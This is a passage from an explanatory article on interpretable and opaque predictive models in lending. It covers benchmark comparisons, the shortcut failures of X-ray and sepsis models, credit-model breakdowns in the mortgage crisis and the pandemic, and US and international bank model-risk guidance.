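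An additive model can go further, especially if it includes a few pairs of inputs. Each pair adds a term such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂) to the sum of curves, which lets the effect of high card use, say, depend on income. A person can read the term's values from a coloured grid. The most widely tested version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it works. The program fits a shallow tree to the remaining errors using a single input, then does the same with the next input, and keeps cycling through them all. The curve for income is the sum of every tree that used income. The program then picks out pairs of inputs that matter together, and it averages the curves over models built on different subsamples to make them more stable.

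An EBM uses boosting, like XGBoost, but restricts each tree to one input or a pair of inputs. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, so a lender that wants a readable model has to limit how many the model includes.

The lender can also build what it already knows into the model. For example, a monotonic constraint can keep predicted risk from falling as missed payments rise, which removes strange dips that a small sample can produce. Rudin describes a range from fully transparent models to lightly restricted ones, and places such constraints at the lightly restricted end. A boosting model that meets them is still too complex to follow.

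The search takes computing time and skilled work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found that optimal trees took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary ones. The optimal trees were much smaller and slightly less accurate. But each final training run was limited to 300 seconds on a single processor core, so even the slower training took only minutes. The skilled work is likely to cost more than the computing. Someone has to choose the constraints, prepare meaningful inputs and inspect the curves, and as Rudin admits, many organisations have no analysts with that training. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

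### What the comparisons found

An early public test came in 2018, when the credit scoring company FICO ran a challenge on explainable machine learning. Entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data. This result comes from a single dataset and predates tabular foundation models.

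In a broader test, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets, tuning all of them and making 68,500 model runs. Their paper, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, concludes that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This supports Rudin's claim that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but an interpretable model could still do worse on a particular dataset.

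Billa and colleagues offer the widest comparison for a lender choosing among interpretable models. They tested 16 method-and-task combinations on 216 datasets, 79 of which had a yes-or-no outcome like default. The EBM did slightly better than the other methods on those 79. The others' results overlapped too much to rank clearly, except that naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated to one another within each outcome group, did badly. They also could not predict from a dataset's size, balance or shape which method would do best, so a lender has to try several.

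Billa and colleagues also tested the models on data that differed from the training data. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. For numerical outcomes, they left a quarter of the range out of training and tested on it. EBMs stayed at or near the top. In the numerical tests, decision trees and polynomial regression fell behind, while LASSO, the penalised regression, held up better. A doubled default rate is a realistic test for a lender. But the tests didn't cover changes in how borrowers' characteristics relate to default, the kind of drift Wang and Perkins suspected in the LendingClub data. They also included no opaque models, so the results can't show how much accuracy a lender would give up by choosing an interpretable one.

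Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) did include both kinds in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. They measured the percentage of correct classifications on four collections of datasets. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, and TICL³ is their new method.

| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | TICL³ | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
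| CC-18 (69) | 76.4 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The EBM roughly tied with CatBoost on two collections and trailed it by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the others. Much of the gap between logistic regression and boosting therefore came from logistic regression fitting straight lines where the EBM fits curves. The foundation model was still 1.4 to 5.1 points ahead of the EBM. The training sets had at most 1,600 rows, so a lender with 100,000 loans may see a different gap.

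TICL³ closes most of the remaining gap. It uses TabICLv2 to find the 400 training cases most similar to the new one, and combines a general linear formula with a correction fitted to those cases. The inputs' contributions add up exactly to the model's score. But TabICLv2 is opaque, and it supplies the targets for the formula as well as choosing the cases. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that an input with a weight of zero can still have influenced the prediction by changing which cases the network selected. Whether TICL³ counts as interpretable depends on whether a lender has to explain only the arithmetic or the whole process.

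The largest current ranking that includes an EBM is TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets from many fields. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3*, a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91 percent of comparisons, and an untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000. Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so the benchmark also reports how far below each method's error the best method's error was, on average. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the ranking of 99 entries at the end of October 2026, from which these four are taken:

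| Method | Elo | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,389 | 16.9% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |

These ratings imply that the EBM would beat the linear model on about 83 percent of datasets, lose to CatBoost on about 73 percent, and lose to Kumo-Tabular on nearly 99 percent. If the best method on a dataset had an AUC of 0.80, the average shortfalls in error (one minus AUC) would correspond to AUCs of about 0.79 for Kumo-Tabular, 0.76 for CatBoost, 0.75 for the EBM and 0.69 for the linear model.

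The interpretable model is close to boosting but clearly behind the best opaque models. The leading models have also changed quickly. Conventional neural networks and boosting programs held the top places on the first leaderboard, in *TabArena* (2025). By late 2026 foundation models held them, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a new version of the model LimiX-2 ahead of Kumo-Tabular among 109 entries. Rudin made her claim about neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, and it has held up fairly well for those. The evidence now suggests that interpretable models really do trail foundation models on average, although they may not on a lender's own data.

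### The case for putting accuracy first

Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect, drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he argued that statisticians relied too heavily on simple models whose form they assumed in advance. He thought that accurate prediction generally required more complex methods, and that a model that predicts poorly is an unreliable guide to the process behind the data, even if it is easy to interpret. In his view, analysts should first find the most accurate model and then extract information from it, such as which inputs its predictions depend on.

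The Rashomon effect partly supports Breiman, because if ten simple models fit equally well and each emphasises different inputs, reading one of them doesn't reveal what causes default. Rudin agrees that such models needn't describe causes. She sees the variety as an advantage, because an expert can choose the model that is easiest to understand without losing accuracy. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A scientist who wants to know why people default has good reason to worry about which of the ten models to choose, but a lender that has to tell an applicant how it reached a decision only needs an accurate account of the model it used. Breiman's argument is stronger for the lender when the interpretable model is measurably worse, because some applicants then get a wrong decision, even if the lender can explain it clearly.

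In some fields the accuracy gap is large. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, where a single pixel means nothing and a short list of inputs is no help. She points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. These were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train. A person can see which parts the network matched, but because the measure of similarity is itself learned, the matched pictures don't show why the network rates two heads as similar.

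Another objection is that "interpretable" is too vague to test the claim. Rudin says there can be no all-purpose definition, and that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. A broader definition makes it harder to imagine a problem that would prove her wrong. Researchers disagree about what qualifies. Billa and colleagues count a method that predicts from the nearest past cases as interpretable, and find it odd that Kruschel and colleagues gave decision trees a low mark for interpretability. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, propose a scoring system, but any such score depends on which features its designers reward.

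The same problem arises with additive models. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Each part of an EBM is readable and the contributions to any one score are exact, but a model with 60 curves and 20 grids is far beyond that limit. A lender can avoid arguing about what counts as "interpretable" by writing down its requirements before it sees any results. For example, it could require at most 15 inputs, no more than five grids, predicted risk that never falls as missed payments rise, and charts that loan officers can use to work out a sample of scores. If the best model that meets those requirements is still less accurate than the opaque one by more than the lender's chosen margin, the gap is how much accuracy the lender would give up for that kind of interpretability on its own data.

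## Why validated models fail after deployment

The invented lender's results so far, including the small gap between its additive model and its boosting model, all come from loans it has already made. A model can pass a properly run test on those loans and still predict badly once the lender starts using it. Both opaque models and models with short, simple formulas have failed this way. In some of these cases a person who read the formula could have spotted the fault, but in others only new data could have revealed it.

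### Four kinds of distribution shift

In covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, but people with the same records still default at the same rate. For example, a lender that has mostly served homeowners might start advertising to students. Its model was trained on few students, so its estimates for them are unreliable. The AUC can fall even if every predicted probability is right, because similar applicants are harder to rank than varied ones.

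In label shift, the default rate changes, but defaulters and repayers each look the same as a group. Suppose a recession raises the share of applicants who will default from 5 to 10 percent. The AUC stays the same because neither group has changed, but every predicted probability is now too low. The odds of default have risen from 5:95 to 10:90, a factor of 2.11, so an applicant with a predicted risk of 20 percent has an actual risk of about 35 percent. Recalibration corrects this error. The tests in which Billa and colleagues changed the share of positive cases were tests of label shift, the easiest of the four kinds to correct.

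Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and default. While house prices rise, a small deposit on a mortgage matters little, because a borrower who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan. When prices fall, the same borrower may owe more than the house is worth. Risk then rises much more for some applicants than for others, so the model's ranking of applicants is wrong and recalibration can't fix it.

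Finally, using a model can change people's behaviour or the lender's data. If brokers find out that the model favours applicants with low card balances, they will tell clients to pay off their cards the day before applying and borrow again the week after. A low balance then becomes a weaker sign of a careful borrower. The lender can also record repayments only from applicants the model approves.

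### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the outcome in a model's own data but not where people want to use the model, such as the word "portable" on X-rays in Rudin's example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much shortcuts can raise a neural network's test score. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images.

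They trained the same type of neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, and tested each version on patients it had not seen. These are the AUCs:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

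The network trained on data from both hospitals scored an AUC of 0.931 in the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual hospitals. The difference comes from comparing patients across hospitals. About nine in ten images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten without it came from NIH, so a model that recognises the hospital will usually rank a patient with pneumonia above one without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

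A separate network correctly identified which hospital an image came from for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and 5 percent overall had pneumonia. When the two hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the intervals around its two figures overlap,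 but the higher held-out score clearly brought no improvement there.

Nobody can interpret a network with seven million parameters, but testing this one on the Indiana images exposed the problem. Scoring each hospital separately would have exposed it too. Using a single hospital's data wouldn't have removed it, because at Mount Sinai a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department ones every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different makers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. A lender that pools loans from a risky broker and safe branches can get a similarly inflated AUC if any input reveals where a loan came from.

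Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so a model could separate them nearly perfectly by recognizing the source instead of the disease. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, describes an audit of such models by DeGrave, Janizek, Lee and their colleagues. They trained networks as the published papers described. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the audit covered hundreds of models. The network's design made little difference compared with the choice of data, so a newer design would probably not have fixed the problem.

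Tests on outside images revealed a problem, and post-hoc methods helped identify it. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, often highlighted text, arrows and corners. Such maps can mislead, but the team also swapped the text markers between positive and negative images and confirmed that the networks depended on them. DeGrave thought that doctors rarely or never used these models on patients, so the team found the flaw before the models were widely used.

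Accuracy can also fall within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports on a COVID-19 X-ray model that had an AUC of 0.76 on its original set of patients. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set, which overlapped with the first in time but extended 11 months past it.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

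In the pneumonia study, the shortcut raised the held-out score, so any method that maximizes that score would tend to produce a model that uses the shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem. A model that uses a shortcut often scores the same on held-out data as one that doesn't. They call a procedure for building models underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Such models belong to a Rashomon set, where Rudin hopes to find a simple one. D'Amour and colleagues show that these models can behave very differently on new data, and that which one the developer gets may depend on chance.

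"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All of them classified about 75.9 percent of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The paper also describes ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. Their AUCs varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

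Linear models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Neighbouring genetic variants are so closely correlated that researchers usually keep one from each cluster, and each model used a different selection. The models performed about equally well on British people, but their performance varied widely on people from other backgrounds. The models' rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135).

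Even a model with two parameters can be underspecified. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D, but early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. The growth rate is 0.3 a day if β is 1.3 a day and D is one day, and also if β is 0.4 a day and D is ten days. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak about 3 percent of the population is infectious in the first version and about 40 percent in the second.

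A readable formula helps here because doctors may know from other evidence how long patients stay infectious and can rule out one of the versions. A lender could similarly have two scorecards, one that rewards years in the same job and one that rewards years at the same address. If job and address stability are closely correlated in its records, the scorecards will perform equally well on held-out loans. They may perform differently when the lender expands to a city where people with steady jobs often move house. An analyst who reads both scorecards can anticipate this and choose between them before the expansion.

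With an opaque model, the lender can train several copies with different random numbers and see where their predictions disagree, for instance on applicants from a new region. This is only a partial check, because the copies can agree and all be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues point out that such results apply to one trained copy, not to the method that produced it. The lender therefore has to test the copy it will use, and test again whenever it refits the model. Their 2020 experiments didn't include loans.

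### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic, the largest US supplier of medical records software, released a model that regularly recalculates each hospital patient's risk. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which people could in principle read, but Epic kept it proprietary. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

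Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent), although it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18 percent). Only 843 of the stays with an alert (12 percent) involved sepsis.

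In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's tool performed worse than the company had claimed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after clinicians had stepped in. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

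In a later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan, the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. That fell to 62 percent when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent, barely better than chance, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture (a test for infection). The researchers suspect that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered.

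This shortcut exists in every hospital, unlike a mark on an X-ray, so a test at another hospital would also have overstated the model's performance if it had counted predictions from the whole stay. The researchers found the fault with outside data only because they limited the test to predictions that came early enough to be useful.

Publishing the formula would probably have helped too. The first version used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who saw this could have asked how a warning helps once treatment has begun. But Epic used the billing codes to build the model, and they don't appear in its weights, so finding that fault required a description of the training data.

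Results elsewhere were mixed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can refit it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems:

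| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version, which is more opaque, beat the first at every site. Boosting may not be the reason, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and added local refitting. The best alert threshold varied so much between hospitals that one copying another's could miss many patients or get many false alarms. The results also exclude the 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before the blood count the model needs was available.

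The alerts were live during this study, which may have made the model look better than it was. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis. The sepsis rate didn't change after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, the AUC was 0.89 on the consensus definition and 0.85 and 0.94 on two others. They found no decline over the study's five and a half months.

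In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version and 95 used the second.

### Credit models in the mortgage crisis and the pandemic

The best-documented failure of credit models in an economic shock happened during the US subprime mortgage crisis. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. The model predicted too few defaults from 2001 onwards, and the shortfall grew as lenders sold more of their loans to investors. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, cite a similar exercise in which a model built on 2003 loans underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by roughly 40 percent.

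Falling house prices caused only part of the error. The model already underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. About half of the error remained when Rajan and colleagues kept refitting the model on newer loans and accounted for later house prices.

They attribute the rest to a change in how lenders worked. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to find out things that aren't in the file, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. Investors who buy loans see only documented facts such as the credit score, so a lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to ask about anything else. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them and turns away 20, half of whom would have defaulted. Of the 80 who get loans, 8 default, so a model built on those loans predicts a 10 percent risk. If the lender stops interviewing and lends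 to all 100, 18 default.

The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, the people lenders learn most about from an interview, and smaller for loans with full documentation.

Reading the model wouldn't have revealed the problem, because its weights were right for the loans used to fit it. An out-of-time test might not have either. When Rajan and colleagues built a model on early loans with little documentation and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero, so a lender that ran this test in 2001 would have been reassured. To foresee the failure, the lender would have needed to know that the predictions depended on interviews and that lenders were giving up interviews.

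Kiefer and Mayock compared logistic regression with random forests, a machine learning method, on mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. Both quickly became less accurate on later loans, including those made after the crisis. Training the models on a mix of good and bad years generally made the regression more stable but did little to stabilize the random forest. This is some evidence for the simpler model and agrees with Wang and Perkins's findings at LendingClub.

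In 2020 credit models erred in the opposite direction. Unemployment jumped, and the models forecast a wave of defaults that had not arrived by August (deRitis, 2020, *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*). *Credit card loss forecasting* (2024) describes large forecast errors at many banks that year. Government support had weakened the link between losing a job and defaulting.

The inputs changed too. The Federal Reserve (2021) found that a rise in credit scores in 2020 was concentrated among people with the lowest scores and was largely driven by forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause payments. A score of 600 could therefore mean something different after the pause than before it, whether the lender used a scorecard or a boosting model.

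Recent work suggests that lenders can correct for some of this. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that models at first ranked borrowers least accurately during the pandemic. They ranked borrowers most accurately in that period once the researchers added inputs that separate the effects of a loan's age, the calendar date and the year the loan was made. This worked for both logistic regression and boosted trees, and neither got much worse on later loans.

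Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, argue that lenders should keep adapting their models, because fixed ones degrade in use. But a lender that refitted automatically on data from 2020 could end up with a model in which losing a job barely raises the predicted risk of default.

### What a reader can catch

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a simple model that failed. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues describe it in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). It estimated P, the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, from Q, the share of Google searches that matched 45 phrases:

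ln(P/(1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(Q/(1 − Q))

An automated search had picked the phrases from 50 million candidates. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures on later data that Google had not used to fit it, so it passed an out-of-time test.

Google's flu model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, and Google revised it. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's own changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, led people to make more of the searches that the model counted.

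Google didn't publish the 45 search phrases behind its flu estimates, though doing so might have helped a little. Its engineers had read the candidates and removed some about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. But a phrase about flu symptoms looks sensible, and a reader couldn't tell from it that healthy people would soon search for it more often. Comparing the estimates with the official figures as they came in revealed the error.

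*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which reading a model was much more useful. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produced readable rules from the same data, yielded the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

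Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because the model predicted a low risk would have withheld the treatment that was keeping their death rate low. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others they couldn't see, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

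Data from another hospital would probably not have exposed this fault, because other hospitals also give such patients intensive care and the network's predictions would have looked accurate there too. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model that was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. Asthma also lowered the predicted risk in that model, but doctors could see the asthma term and correct it.

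This protection works only if someone notices the fault. The asthma rule is easy to notice because it contradicts what every doctor knows, but everyone might miss a smaller distortion in one of 40 curves. A team could also have found the fault in the neural network by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in patients' records and seeing the predicted risk fall, but only if someone had thought to test asthma.

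Lenders can create the same kind of pattern. Suppose a card issuer gives very low credit limits to customers who have been through a debt repayment plan. Those customers rarely default because they can't borrow much, so a model built on the issuer's records will predict that they are low risk. If the issuer then uses the model to set limits, it will raise the limits of these customers. An out-of-time test won't reveal the mistake if the test data also come from accounts with the old limits. With an additive model, an analyst can see on the chart that a repayment plan lowers the predicted risk, and ask why.

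## Approving and monitoring an opaque model in a bank

An analyst can find a fault like the card issuer's only by searching the model for problems, and the people who built the model are often badly placed to do that, so banks give the job to someone else. Model risk management is the set of procedures banks use to approve, check, monitor and retire models. An opaque model needs approval under these procedures before it can decide on any loans.

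### From developer to approval

Suppose the invented lender is a bank, and its developers want to replace the scorecard with the boosting model. They start by writing down what the model is for, such as ranking applications for unsecured personal loans. They also record where the data came from, which inputs they tried and dropped, how they tuned the model, and how it performed in testing.

A validator who had no part in building the model then looks for reasons not to use it. A good validator starts from the raw loan records instead of the developers' finished table, because mistakes such as leaked test data usually happen when the developers prepare that table. A committee or a senior risk officer reads the developers' and validator's reports and approves the model, rejects it or approves it with conditions.

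The bank enters an approved model in its inventory, a register that typically lists each model's owner, version, permitted uses and known weaknesses. Staff monitor the model once it is in use. Internal auditors check that everyone involved carried out their duties, generally without repeating the validation.

US bank regulators call the validator's work "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as critical analysis by experts who know enough to judge the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Standing matters because a validator who objects to a model expected to be worth $720,000 a year needs the power to delay it.

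The validator can challenge each line of a scorecard, for example by asking why five years at the same address should earn 30 points. The boosting model has no such lines, so the validator has to challenge the data, how the developers built the model and how it behaves when tested.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

SR 11-7 was the main US standard for 15 years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

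SR 11-7 made conceptual soundness, the quality of a model's design and assumptions, central to validation. This works well for a logistic regression, whose assumptions can be listed on a page, but is harder to apply to several hundred decision trees that a program chose because they reduced the error. SR 26-2 keeps conceptual soundness but gives banks more freedom in how they assess it. The agencies write that reviewing a model's theory may be important for some models, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

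That sentence helps a bank that wants to use an opaque model, but it doesn't specify how good the interpretability measures must be or how closely the benchmark must match the model. The validator still has to examine the choice of data, the assumptions and the developers' tests.

The agencies also say a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity. They combine inherent risk with materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. If the bank uses the boosting model and the scorecard for the same loan decisions, they are equally material, so the more complex boosting model carries more risk overall and should get a tougher review. A boosting model used only to choose who receives a marketing email might need little more than an entry in the inventory and occasional monitoring.

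SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies heavily on complex models, which could include a small lender that uses a boosting model to make its credit decisions.

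The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. It covers other AI models, so it clearly applies to gradient boosting. It doesn't mention tabular foundation models such as TabPFN-3. It seems to cover TabPFN-3 when a bank uses it to estimate the probability of default, because the model then returns only a probability and takes no action, but a bank would be wise to check with its examiner.

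In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still a plan when Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) came out in May, and it doesn't appear to have been published by early December. The American Bankers Association's president, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2026), welcomed the guidance itself and said the old version had made it harder for banks to innovate. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own.

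*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that examiners' questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations by June. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for its examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

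In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new name for AI and doesn't refer to the systems' capability. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems and that the April principles apply to the rest. The boosting model therefore stays mainly under SR 26-2.

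The framework usefully adds that a bank may classify a system by the consequences of failure and the amount of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated it is. By that standard, a simple scorecard that automatically rejects loan applicants could need tighter controls than a neural network that only advises a loan officer.

### Positions outside the United States

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on May 1, 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. OSFI's *Backgrounder* says the guideline prohibits no modelling approach. In the letter accompanying the guideline, OSFI says it added guidance on explainability throughout a model's life because institutions had asked for more. How much an institution has to do depends on its size and risk.

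In 2023, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23, a statement of principles for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. It lets banks count a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity, which can put the model in a higher risk tier and bring closer review. Like the Canadian guideline, it doesn't ban opaque models.

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Managing explanations* that regulators may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but it presents its writers' views and not the institution's. According to cdbf.ch, a Swiss site on banking law, the reason for the proposal is that existing rules, applied strictly, would in effect prohibit the most advanced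 models.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. They suggest that regulators might allow complex models only for certain exposures, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model's output. This makes sense because an error in such a model can endanger the bank, and because the bank gains if the model understates its risks.

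### Testing a model nobody can read

A validator can learn a good deal about the boosting model without following its trees, by choosing its inputs and studying its outputs. The first job is to repeat the out-of-time test with the longest gap the data allow. The second is to test the model on groups it hasn't seen. The developers can rebuild it without loans from one region or broker, test it on those loans, and repeat this for each region and broker. If the boosting model loses much more accuracy than the scorecard on the excluded groups, it has probably learned local patterns that won't carry over to a new market.

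Small groups limit what this test can show. In a region with only 100 defaults, a lead of 0.015 could disappear by chance.

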